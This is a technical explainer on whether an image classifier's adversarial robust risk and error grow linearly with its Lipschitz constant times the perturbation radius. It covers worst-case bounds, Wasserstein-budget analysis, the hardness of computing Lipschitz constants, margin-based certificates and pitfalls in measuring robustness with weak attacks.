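# Does the robust error of a trained neural network grow linearly with its Lipschitz constant times the size of the input shift?

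## The claim and the three tests it needs

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs. If an image classifier has a constant of 10, moving an image by one unit moves the network's output by at most ten units. Researchers use the constant to reason about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. The basic guarantee is that if no input moves further than a radius ε, the average loss rises by at most a fixed multiple of the Lipschitz constant times ε.

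This ceiling does not imply that doubling the Lipschitz constant or the radius doubles the damage. Only measurements on trained networks can show whether it does.

### Classifiers, loss and risk

A classifier f takes an input x, such as a list of pixel values, and returns a score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. A loss function turns the logits and the correct class y into a number that is large when the fit is bad. Training usually uses log-loss, which converts the logits into probabilities and returns minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Risk is the average loss over the distribution of inputs.

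Robust risk, R(ε), is the average loss after an adversary replaces each input with the point within distance ε that gives the largest loss. R(0) is the ordinary risk. The excess robust risk, R(ε) − R(0), is never negative because the adversary can leave any input unchanged.

Robust error is the same quantity with the 0–1 loss, which counts 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The guarantee does not cover it directly, because the 0–1 loss jumps where one class overtakes another and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten also raises its Lipschitz constant tenfold without changing any prediction, so the robust error stays the same at every radius. Any link between the constant and robust error must therefore account for the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.

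### Norms and Lipschitz constants

Both "distance" and "change" need a norm. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any coordinate. If every pixel in a 28 by 28 image changes by 0.1, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1 but the ℓ2 distance is 2.8. A radius or a Lipschitz constant therefore means little unless the norm is stated. For this reason, the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines a separate constant for each pair of input and output norms.

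The global Lipschitz constant L is the supremum of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of distinct inputs. At almost every input, the network has a Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. In ℓ2, L also equals the supremum over these inputs of the Jacobian's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) start from this form in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*.

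The local Lipschitz constant is the same ratio with both points confined to a stated region. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, define it for any open set and any choice of norms. The distinction matters here because an adversary with a small radius can only move inputs to points near the data. Suppose a function of one variable has slope 1 up to x = 10 and slope 100 beyond it, and all the data lie between 0 and 5. Its global constant is 100, so multiplying that constant by a shift of 0.1 gives 10, but shifting a data point by 0.1 changes the output by only 0.1.

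### Two kinds of shift

In the setting described so far every input has its own allowance: each may move by up to ε, and an allowance that one input leaves unused does not pass to another. The alternative is to limit only the average distance moved. If that limit is ρ, an adversary facing 100 inputs with ρ = 0.1 has a total of 10 units to spend, and may move all the inputs by 0.1, or ten of them by 1 and leave ninety in place. For whole distributions the corresponding limit is on the Wasserstein distance (W1), the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. (Labels stay fixed throughout; only inputs move.)

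In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) drew this contrast for linear classifiers. They called sets with a separate allowance for each input "box-type" and studied budgets on the total movement as the alternative. The average budget ρ is more permissive than the per-input limit ε when the two are equal, because any shift that moves every input by at most ε also moves them by at most ε on average. Robust risk is therefore at least as high under the budget as under the per-input limit.

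### The bound

The form of the guarantee that later work quotes comes from Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, a paper on training networks whose layers each have a small Lipschitz constant. Write λ for the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the logits. Then

R(ε) ≤ R(0) + λ · L · ε.

The logits change by at most L·ε, so the loss on each input, and therefore the average loss, changes by at most λ·L·ε. If the shift is limited to ρ on average, the bound is λ·L·ρ. For log-loss, Cisse and colleagues give λ as at most √2 in the ℓ2 norm and at most 2 in the ℓ∞ norm. With a clean risk of 0.3, λ = √2, L = 10 and ε = 0.1 in ℓ2, the robust risk is at most 0.3 + 1.41, or about 1.71.

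Cisse and colleagues write only that the bound "suggests" that the constant can control sensitivity to adversarial examples. Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, restate the inequality and go further, inferring that "smaller Lipschitz bounds indicate a more robust model". Their experiments fit that inference, since networks trained on squared error had smaller Lipschitz bounds than those trained on log-loss and generally kept more accuracy under attack. But changing the training loss also changes the scale of the outputs and the margins, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of L.

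Confirming the bound, even on a thousand networks, would not test the linear claim. A network whose risk did not rise at all would satisfy the inequality, as would one whose risk rose with the square of ε at first and then went flat, provided the curve stayed under the bound. The inequality also still holds if L is overestimated, because that only raises the right-hand side.

### Three tests

The linear claim breaks into three parts that an experiment can check separately.

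The *radius test* measures one network's excess robust risk at many radii and checks whether the points lie on a straight line through the origin.

This test must eventually fail when applied to error, because error cannot exceed 100%. Saito and Roy's results show how early this can happen. They attacked a DenseNet, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, by changing each image in small steps to increase the loss. The version trained on log-loss had an error of 6.7% on clean images, 69.9% at ε = 0.02, 95.0% at 0.04 and 95.9% at 0.08. The first 0.02 of radius added about 63 percentage points, the next 0.02 added 25, and the following 0.04 added one. The errors under attack are lower bounds on robust error, since a stronger attack might find more mistakes. A fair test uses a loss with no upper limit, or radii small enough that the 100% limit does not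 affect the result.

The *network test* checks whether excess robust risk is proportional to L across different networks at a fixed radius. Proportionality is a much stronger requirement than agreement in rank. Three networks with constants of 10, 100 and 1,000 and excess risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are in perfect rank order, but the risk only triples while L grows 100-fold, so L is a very poor predictor of the size of the risk.

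The *pooled test* puts every network and every radius on one plot, with L·ε on the horizontal axis. If the radius test and the network test both pass exactly, all the points must lie on one line through the origin, and the plot adds only the slope of that line. A slope of λ means that the bound is an equality. A slope of λ/100 means that the linear form is right but the bound is 100 times too large. The points could also fall on a single curve that bends, which would mean that the error depends on L·ε but not linearly.

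### A case that passes all three

Linear scorers show what it would look like for the claim to hold. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let the score be w·x, and let the loss be the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·(w·x)). The loss is zero when the signed score y·(w·x) is at least 1. Below 1, the loss rises one unit for each unit the signed score falls. An example is active if its signed score is below 1.

The worst ℓ2 shift of length ε moves the input along w, away from the correct label, and lowers the signed score by exactly ‖w‖₂·ε. An active example stays active as its score falls, so its loss rises by the same amount. If every example is active, the excess robust risk is therefore ‖w‖₂·ε. The scorer's Lipschitz constant is ‖w‖₂ and the hinge's is 1, so the bound holds with equality.

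The weight vector w = (3, 4) has length 5. On three examples, its signed scores are 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4, so the losses are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4, and the risk is 0.7. At ε = 0.1, every signed score drops by 0.5, the losses become 0.7, 1.0 and 1.9, and the risk rises to 1.2. The table repeats the calculation at a second radius, and for scorers with half and twice the weights on the same three inputs.

| w | L | ε | L·ε | Clean risk | Robust risk | Excess |
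|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 0.50 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 1.80 |

The first two scorers pass every test, and the pooled slope is 1. The scorer with w = (6, 8) does not pass them all. Doubling the weights raised the first example's signed score to 1.6, so a shift must lower that score by 0.6 before the example's loss changes. Below a radius of 0.06, this example contributes nothing and the excess is only two-thirds of L·ε. The scorer is still linear, but one example now has a surplus, which good training is meant to produce for most of the data.

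Under an average budget, the same scorer's worst-case loss again grows linearly. With ρ = 0.1 and three examples, the adversary can shift the inputs by 0.3 units in total, and can use all of it on the example that the scorer already gets wrong. That example's loss rises from 1.8 to 4.8, so the average rises by 1.0, which is exactly L·ρ. Xu and colleagues proved more generally that when no linear classifier separates the data perfectly, the worst case under a total budget adds exactly the norm of w times that budget to the total hinge loss. The radius test can therefore give different answers for ε and ρ on the same classifier.

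The norm in that statement is the dual of the one that measures the shift. The dual of ℓ2 is also ℓ2, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute weights ‖w‖₁. With w = (3, 4), a shift of size ε can therefore lower the score by 5ε if measured in ℓ2 and by 7ε if measured in ℓ∞. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this to explain why classifiers with many inputs are so fragile. If n weights have average absolute size m, an ℓ∞ shift of size ε can move the score by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels even if ε stays fixed. The paper's linear model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had 1.6% error on unshifted images and 99% at ε = 0.25.

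They also explained why the linear calculation would not carry over to deep networks. In logistic regression, the term ε‖w‖₁ sits inside the loss, so its effect fades when the model classifies an example confidently. With several classes, a single shift usually cannot be the worst case for every class's weights at once. A direct penalty on the norm of the weights ignores both effects. When they trained deeper networks on handwritten digits, adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) worked well at ε = 0.25, while a norm penalty on the first layer alone was too strong at a coefficient of 0.0025. This suggests that norm times radius greatly overestimates the risk, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment showed that the penalty spoiled training and did not measure risk.

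### Why L has to be an estimate

For a linear scorer, L is the length of w, which can be computed in one line of arithmetic. Most networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Such a network is linear within any region of inputs where the same units are on, and its Jacobian there is the product of the weight matrices with the "off" units deleted. L is the largest norm of this Jacobian over all the on/off patterns that some input can produce. Twenty hidden units allow up to about a million patterns, and a hundred allow up to about 10³⁰.

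Scaman and Virmaux proved that deciding whether L is below a given number is NP-hard, even for a network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs. No algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP, so a general shortcut through this list is unlikely to exist. Their proof starts from maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which was already known to be NP-hard. They choose the weights so that each corner of the cube corresponds to an on/off pattern and the value of the quadratic there corresponds to the squared norm of the Jacobian. A fast method for computing L would then also solve the quadratic problem quickly.

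Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard in general. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network, assuming a standard conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extended the hardness of exact computation to every ℓp norm. They also showed, under the same conjecture, that enumerating the linear regions is essentially the best possible general method. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a 28-by-28 image has 784.

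These are worst-case results, and the Lipschitz constant of a particular trained network may be easier to compute. Scaman and Virmaux could use a grid search when the input had only a few dimensions. Jordan and Dimakis built an exact solver, LipMIP, that often runs much faster than its exponential worst case, but they did not expect it to scale to large image classifiers. Tests on networks of practical size have to use an estimate, either an upper bound (most often the product of the layers' spectral norms) or a lower bound from Jacobians at sampled inputs.

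Errors in the estimate of L can affect the network test and the pooled test, but not the radius test, which doesn't use L. Suppose the linear law were exactly true. If the estimate were ten times too large for every network, the network test would still pass, but the pooled slope would be a tenth of its real value. If the estimate were ten times too large for one network and a thousand times too large for another, the points would scatter and both tests would fail, even though the law held.

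## What theory predicts the curve should look like

The proof of the bound λ·L·ε combines three inequalities. How close a trained network comes to equality in each one largely determines the shape of its curve.

### Per-input shifts

Take an example with input x and label y, and let x′ be any point within ε of x. The loss ℓ is λ-Lipschitz in the logits and the logits are L-Lipschitz in the input. Composing the two gives

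|ℓ(f(x′), y) − ℓ(f(x), y)| ≤ λ·‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ λ·L·‖x′ − x‖ ≤ λ·L·ε.

The adversary's best choice of x′ obeys the same limit, and averaging over the examples gives the bound.

Because the risk is an average, it reaches the bound only if all three steps are tight for almost every example. The first step is tight only if the logits move in the direction that increases the loss fastest, starting from a point where the loss increases at the full rate λ. The second is tight only if the network stretches distances by a factor of L around the example, and L is the maximum over all inputs. The third is easy to make tight because the adversary can use its whole radius.

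With log-loss, confident correct predictions fall far short of that last requirement. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − e_y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and e_y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. With two classes, the length of this gradient is √2·(1 − p_y), which approaches λ = √2 only as the correct class's probability falls to zero. At p_y = 0.99 it is 0.014, a hundredth of λ. Training pushes p_y towards 1 on most examples, so a well-trained network's curve should start far below the line. The curve may then steepen, because a shift that lowers p_y also makes the gradient larger.

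For a differentiable loss and a very small radius, the excess robust risk is approximately ε times the average length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. The bound replaces this average with the largest possible length. A network can therefore pass the radius test at small radii even if the slope is only weakly related to L.

At larger radii, the per-input curve can steepen or flatten. For the linear scorer with w = (6, 8), doubling the radius more than doubled the excess, so the curve steepened. If the loss has an upper limit, the curve must eventually flatten.

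### Shifts on an average budget

For W1 shifts the proof goes through a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein. Let P be the original distribution of inputs and Q the shifted one. The theorem equates W1(P, Q) with the largest value of E_Q[g] − E_P[g] over all functions g whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Write h for the loss as a function of the input, and Λ = λ·L for the limit on its Lipschitz constant. Then h/Λ is one of the candidates for g, so

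E_Q[h] − E_P[h] ≤ Λ·W1(P, Q) ≤ Λ·ρ.

The bound uses only the easy half of the theorem, which can be checked directly. Any plan for turning P into Q moves each bit of mass from a point x to a point x′. The loss on that bit rises by at most Λ·‖x′ − x‖, so the average loss rises by at most Λ times the average distance moved. The smallest average distance over all plans is W1(P, Q), so the average loss rises by at most Λ·W1(P, Q). The harder half of the theorem guarantees that some function g reaches the maximum for each pair P and Q. But g is tailored to the pair, and there is no particular reason to expect a trained network's loss to resemble it.

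The same line is also an upper bound for the cases between W1 and the per-input setting. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) proves this Lipschitz bound for "type-p" Wasserstein distances, which average the p-th power of the distance moved and then take the p-th root. Raising p penalizes long moves more heavily, and in the limit each input has its own cap on how far it can move, as in the per-input setting. The risk curves for all these distances therefore stay at or below the same line, with the W1 curve highest, so if the line fits only one curve, it must be the W1 curve.

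### When the line is exact

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions under which the W1 bound becomes an equality. Let Λ now be the exact Lipschitz constant of h. The first is that, for some point z₀, the average slope (h(z) − h(z₀)) / ‖z − z₀‖ gets arbitrarily close to Λ at points z arbitrarily far from z₀.

The adversary can then move a fraction ρ/D of the mass a distance D, so the average distance moved is ρ for any D. The average loss rises by about Λ·D·(ρ/D) = Λ·ρ, and the approximation improves as D grows. For example, with Λ = 10 and ρ = 0.1, moving one input in 1,000 by 100 units adds about 1 to the average loss, which is the maximum increase under the bound.

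Convex losses always meet this condition, because the slope of a convex function never falls as one moves in a fixed direction. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses the same construction, moving a smaller and smaller share of the probability mass further and further, to prove that the line is exact for convex Lipschitz losses. This is why the scorer with w = (6, 8) stayed on the line under an average budget but fell below it under a per-input limit.

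The construction must be able to move mass very far. The corresponding theorem in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) gives equality when inputs can lie anywhere in the space, but only an upper bound otherwise. Images occupy only part of the space. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 grey image must stay between 0 and 1, no two images are more than 28 apart in ℓ2, so an adversary cannot move one image in a million a distance of 100,000.

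A bounded loss also violates the condition. If the loss never exceeds B, the excess never exceeds B − R(0), so the line overestimates it once ρ passes (B − R(0))/Λ. Removing both limits still does not guarantee that the line is accurate for a ReLU network, because the network eventually becomes linear along any ray, and its final slope may be much lower than its steepest slope earlier on that ray.

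Liu and colleagues' second condition, meant for bounded inputs, requires a point z₀ with data in every neighbourhood of it, and a second point, at least a fixed distance away, to which the loss rises from z₀ at the maximum rate, Λ. Moving mass from z₀ towards the second point then adds Λ units of loss per unit of distance. Liu and colleagues state the resulting equality without a limit on the radius, but it can't hold at every radius, because the mass near z₀ runs out. If 1% of the data is exactly at z₀ and the second point is 0.5 away, the adversary has used up that mass at ρ = 0.005. If the data is spread out, with no concentration at z₀, the condition guarantees in general only that the curve *starts* with slope Λ.

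Their next lemma does account for the supply. In simplified form, suppose a share m of the data has the steepest gradient, of size S, and that gradients change by at most H per unit of distance. The adversary can spend its whole budget on those examples, moving each by ρ/m. The risk then rises by at least

S·ρ − H·ρ²/m.

The correction is inversely proportional to m, the fraction of examples where the slope reaches its maximum over the data. If that fraction is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100, the linear prediction can break down at a shift one hundredth the size.

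A deep network's loss is not usually convex in its input, even though log-loss is convex in the logits. *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues, 2018) therefore splits the network into its hidden layers and its last linear layer. If the hidden layers have Lipschitz constant A, an input shift of average size ρ becomes a shift of average size at most A·ρ in the features they produce. Log-loss is convex in those features, so the predicted linear growth is exact for feature shifts. It is only an upper bound for input shifts, because an adversary who shifts the features directly may choose combinations that no input can produce, or ones that require a much larger input shift than A suggests.

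The later paper *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Shi and colleagues, 2020) bounds the slack for a loss h using its convex envelope, the largest convex function that never exceeds h. It proves that the W1 increase is at least ρ times the envelope's Lipschitz constant, minus the average gap between h and the envelope. The increase for a nearly convex loss must therefore stay near the line, but the bound is weak when the gap is large.

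A simulation in the same paper seems to favour the linear law even for per-input shifts, but it is weak evidence about deep networks. Cranko and colleagues generated 100 classifiers, each a weighted sum of 100 Gaussian bumps centred on images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each classifier, they plotted the risk under a gradient-based attack against the clean risk plus the Lipschitz constant times the radius, and the points lay close to the diagonal. However, both axes include the clean risk, which pulls points towards the diagonal whenever the increase in risk is comparatively small. The weights were also random rather than trained, and the bumps were as wide as the median distance between images, so these functions probably had few narrow steep regions.

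### Why the W1 curve can only bend downwards

Worst-case risk is a concave function of the average shift budget ρ. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, state this for any measurable loss whose clean risk is not minus infinity. It holds because an adversary can mix shifted distributions. Suppose one distribution gives the highest average loss for a budget of 0.1 and another does so for 0.3. An equal mixture of the two stays within a budget of 0.2, and its average loss is halfway between theirs. The worst-case risk at 0.2 is at least that high, so the curve there lies on or above the chord between 0.1 and 0.3.

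So the excess divided by ρ never rises as ρ grows. The curve may follow the line Λ·ρ for a while, but once it drops below the line, it stays below. A slope fitted at small radii will then be too high at larger ones. Per-input shifts don't guarantee this pattern, because an adversary with a fixed limit for each input cannot shift one input less in order to shift another more.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a formula that shows how the standard bound relates to the true curve. Writing R_W(ρ) for the worst-case risk,

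R_W(ρ) = min over s ≥ 0 of { s·ρ + E[ max over x′ of ( h(x′) − s·‖x′ − x‖ ) ] }.

We can read s as a penalty per unit of distance an input moves. If s = Λ, no move raises the loss by more than its penalty, so every input stays where it is and the expression equals the clean risk plus Λ·ρ, the standard bound. Every other value of s also gives a straight line in ρ that the risk cannot exceed. The true curve is the lowest of these lines at each ρ, and the standard bound is the line that starts from the clean risk.

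### One steep interval

A one-dimensional example shows how far apart the line and the two curves can be. Inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and may move past 1. The loss rises with slope 10 between 0.5 and 0.51 and with slope 0.1 elsewhere. Its Lipschitz constant is 10, so at a radius of 0.1 the bound allows an increase of 1.0.

Under a per-input limit, the adversary moves every input to the right by ε. The gentle slope adds 0.1·ε to the loss on each input. Crossing the steep interval adds another 0.099, and a share ε of the inputs cross it, counting partial crossings as fractions. The average loss therefore rises by 0.1·ε + 0.099·ε = 0.199·ε, which is 0.0199 at ε = 0.1. The relation is exactly linear until ε reaches 0.5, and its slope is the average slope of the loss over the data, 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.199.

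With an average budget the adversary does better by leaving most inputs alone. It first moves the inputs that already lie on the steep interval up to 0.51, gaining 10 units of loss per unit of distance. This uses up a budget of only 0.01²/2 = 0.00005. After that it brings in inputs from further and further to the left, moving everything within a distance D of 0.51 up to that point. The cost is D²/2, so D = √(2ρ), and the increase is

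0.099·√(2ρ) + 0.1·ρ − 0.000495

for budgets between 0.00005 and 0.13. At ρ = 0.1, D is 0.447 and the increase is 0.0538.

| Radius (ε or ρ) | Bound | Increase, average budget | Increase, per-input limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0040 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0145 | 0.0020 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0538 | 0.0199 |

The W1 curve starts with slope 10 and flattens to a slope of 0.32 by ρ = 0.1, where the bound is about 19 times too high. The per-input increase is about a fiftieth of the bound in every row, so the per-input curve passes the radius test perfectly even though its slope is only about L/50.

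This loss meets Liu and colleagues' second condition, since there is data all around 0.5 and the loss rises at its maximum slope of 10 from 0.5 to 0.51, but the equality holds only up to ρ = 0.00005. The convex-envelope guarantee is also uninformative at ρ = 0.1. The envelope is a line of slope 0.1, and the loss exceeds it by 0.049 on average, so the guaranteed increase is 0.01 − 0.049 = −0.039.

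If the steep interval is ten times narrower and ten times steeper, with slope 100 from 0.5 to 0.501, the loss still climbs by 0.1 across it, but L rises from 10 to 100. At a radius of 0.1, the per-input increase in risk goes from 0.0199 to 0.0200, and the W1 increase from 0.0538 to 0.0546. Both increases change by less than 2%, so this pair of functions fails the network test about as badly as a pair can. A ReLU network with a few hidden units can compute either function exactly. The definition of L allows such narrow, steep intervals, but whether training produces them is an empirical question.

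### Replacing the line with a concave curve

Since the W1 curve is concave, a concave bound should fit it better than a straight one. In *Concave Certificates*, Chu (2026) builds such a bound from rate functions. The rate at a data point is the most the loss can rise when that point moves by up to t. Chu takes the largest rate over all data points at each t, draws the lowest concave curve that never falls below these values, and proves that the W1 increase at radius ρ is at most the height of that curve at ρ.

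The proof resembles the Lipschitz one. When mass moves a distance t, its loss rises by at most the height of the curve at t. Because the curve is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the average height over all the mass is at most the height at the average distance. The loss does not have to be convex, differentiable or Lipschitz. When it is Lipschitz, the ordinary line is a concave curve above the rates, so the new bound is never worse.

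In the steep-interval example, an input at 0.5 can gain 10·t up to t = 0.01, and the largest gain after that is 0.099 + 0.1·t. This function is concave, so it is the certificate. At ρ = 0.1 it gives 0.109, which is about twice the true increase of 0.0538, while the straight line gives 1.0. Chu also proves a lower bound, in which each data point receives an equal budget and may send part of its mass further than the rest. For a large sample from this distribution, the lower bound is about 0.036. The two bounds differ by a factor of three, so they would be useful if one could compute them for a real network.

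Computing the rates exactly is often intractable for a complex network. Chu therefore introduces an "adversarial score", a concave curve for each layer that bounds how far the layer's output can move when its input moves by t. Feeding one layer's curve into the next gives a curve for the whole network. This curve can be tighter than the Lipschitz bound when layers saturate. For example, a layer of 16 tanh units has Lipschitz constant 1, so its Lipschitz bound is t, but its score in ℓ2 is 8·tanh(t/8). The score is 0.995 at t = 1 and 6.1 at t = 8, and it never exceeds 8. Softmax and normalisation layers also have curved scores.

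For ReLU units, linear layers and log-loss, Chu lists the score as the Lipschitz constant times t. The score of an ordinary ReLU classifier is therefore a straight line whose slope is the product of the layers' constants. The exact concave certificate for the same network might bend a great deal, as it does in the steep-interval example, but the computable version gives the original bound again.

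Chu tested the score on a small network that does saturate. It had two layers of 16 tanh units and predicted the travel time to the centre of Madrid from a location's two coordinates, using 1,000 points on the road network and absolute error as the loss. The permitted shifts could change the travel times as well as the coordinates. At a radius of 0.001, Chu tracked the score, the Lipschitz line, and a first-order estimate based on the average gradient during training. All three rose as the training loss fell. The score stayed well below the Lipschitz line and fluctuated less than the gradient estimate. As the radius grew from 0 to 0.001, the score also flattened, while the other two grew linearly by construction. The experiment shows that the score is tighter than the Lipschitz line, but Chu did not measure the robust risk itself, so it is unknown how close either is to that risk.

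A second experiment trained convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images with one-step attacks, varying the width, depth and image size. It recorded the gap between training and test accuracy at each attack radius, over ten runs. The gap did not grow sharply in wider or deeper networks, and in many of the settings it followed a concave curve as the radius grew. Chu takes this as reflecting the theory. But the curves have no direct bearing on the radius test, because the accuracy gap is not excess robust risk, and because the networks were retrained at every radius, so the curves do not show how one fixed network responds to larger shifts.

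### Robust error follows the margins

None of the Lipschitz arguments apply directly to robust error, but we can analyze it through the margin, m(x), which is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. If the logits are L-Lipschitz in ℓ2, the difference between any two of them has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2·L, because the vector that subtracts one logit from another has a single 1 and a single −1, and therefore length √2. The margin is the smallest of several such differences, so its Lipschitz constant is also at most √2·L.

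A shift of size ε thus lowers the margin by at most √2·L·ε. An input whose margin is larger than that keeps its correct label, which gives

robust error at ε ≤ share of inputs with m(x) ≤ √2·L·ε.

For a correctly classified input, m(x)/(√2·L) is a certified radius, meaning that the prediction provably cannot change within that distance of the input. Cranko and colleagues credit Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018) with using margins and the network's Lipschitz constant for such certificates.

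Rescaling the logits does not change this form of the bound, because it multiplies the margins and L by the same factor. A network with twice the L and twice the margins of another has the same bound, so we should not expect L alone to predict robust error in the network test.

The right-hand side is the cumulative distribution of the margins, so its shape depends on how the margins are spread. For example, two networks with L = 5 both have a threshold of 7.07·ε. If the first network's margins are evenly spread from 0 to 10, its bound is a straight line from the origin that passes through 7.1% at ε = 0.1 and 14.1% at ε = 0.2 and reaches 100% at ε = 1.41. If the second network's margins are evenly spread from 4 to 6, its bound stays at zero up to ε = 0.57 and reaches 100% at ε = 0.85. The bounds differ even though the networks have the same L and the same average margin.

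Under an average budget, the adversary can shift only the inputs nearest the decision boundary. In the worst case that the Lipschitz constant permits, every margin falls by 7.07 per unit of distance. A budget of ρ = 0.1 is then enough to flip every input within 0.53 of the boundary in the first network, which is 37.6% of the data. The error grows with the square root of ρ, so quadrupling the budget doubles the error. In the second network, flipping any input requires a shift of at least 0.57, and the adversary can flip 8.7% of the data with ρ = 0.05 and 17.0% with ρ = 0.1. Evenly spread margins therefore give a sharply bent curve under an average budget, although they made the per-input bound straight. The average-budget curve is close to straight when the margins are tightly clustered, even though the per-input bound then rises late and steeply.

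The square root is infinitely steep at zero, so no finite multiple of ρ can bound the error there. Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the data sits at a single point and the loss is 0 at that point and 1 everywhere else. Any positive budget raises the worst-case error from 0 to 100%.

Chu's certificate covers the 0–1 loss in principle, since it does not need a Lipschitz constant. But it uses the largest rate over the data, and with the 0–1 loss that rate jumps to 1 at the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest correctly classified input. If that distance is 0.001, the certified bound on the increase in error rises to 100% at ρ = 0.001, although flipping that one image in a test set of 10,000 would add only 0.01 percentage points to the error.

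## Measuring robust risk as the radius grows

The radius test requires estimating the worst-case loss at each radius. Computing that loss exactly is impractical for a large network, so the shape of the measured curve depends on both the network and the estimation method.

### A procedure for one network

The experimenter first fixes the norm and a grid of radii. For ℓ∞ shifts of images, papers usually quote ε in pixel levels out of 255, and 8/255 is a standard benchmark radius for CIFAR-10. A useful grid would run from 1/16 of a level to 16 levels, doubling each time. The smallest radii give the initial slope of the robust risk, and the larger ones show where the risk stops growing linearly.

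At each radius, the experimenter should record both the loss and the error on the same held-out inputs. Log-loss has no upper limit, whereas error can't exceed 100%, but a few inputs can dominate the average log-loss. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, argue that for the same radius the loss rises more on inputs whose clean loss is already high. This is true of a linear two-class scorer with log-loss, but not of every network, because an input with a high loss may lie where the logits are flat. Error is less sensitive to extreme inputs but coarser. On 10,000 test images, an excess error of 0.1 percentage points corresponds to ten images.

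The next step is to bound the worst-case loss from below with an attack and from above with a verifier. An attack searches for a harmful shift, so the loss it finds is at most the worst case. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. A verifier computes limits on each layer's output over the whole allowed region, which gives a loss that no allowed shift can exceed. If an attack flips the predictions on 12% of inputs and a verifier can't rule out flips on 30%, the worst shifts would flip between 12% and 30%.

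A simple check for a straight line is to divide the excess by the radius, which should give the same number everywhere. Equivalently, one can compute an exponent from two neighbouring radii,

b = log(excess₂ / excess₁) / log(ε₂ / ε₁).

An exponent of 1 means linear growth, a higher one means the curve is steepening, and a lower one means it is flattening. For the DenseNet that Saito and Roy attacked, the exponent for the excess error is 0.48 between radii of 0.02 and 0.04, and 0.01 between 0.04 and 0.08.

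The experimenter can then fit a line A·ε, a power law A·εᵇ and a saturating curve such as A·(1 − e^(−ε/c)) to some of the radii and compare their predictions on the rest. All three should give zero excess at zero radius. A line with a free intercept can fit a flattening curve quite well, which would hide the nonlinearity the test is meant to detect.

### How an attack can produce a false line

Suppose the true excess loss is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 at radii of 1, 2 and 3 pixel levels, so it grows with the square of the radius. Larger regions are harder to search, so an attack with a fixed number of steps might find all of the increase at the first radius, half at the second and a third at the third. The measured values would then be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which lie on a straight line. If a verifier gave upper limits of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, both linear and quadratic growth would fit within the range between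 the measured values and these limits, so we could not determine from the experiment which was correct.

Masked gradients make this problem worse. A network masks its gradients when the gradient at an input is a poor guide to where the loss is high nearby, for example because the loss surface is so uneven that a small-step attack stops at a local maximum. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) compares weak and strong attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. One adversarially trained network kept 56.8% accuracy under a weak 20-step attack but only 48.8% under the paper's strongest attack, which tried each wrong class in turn. A network trained to have a nearly linear loss kept 54.2% under the weak attack and 51.1% under the strongest. The weak attack therefore ranked the two networks in the wrong order and understated the first one's error by eight points.

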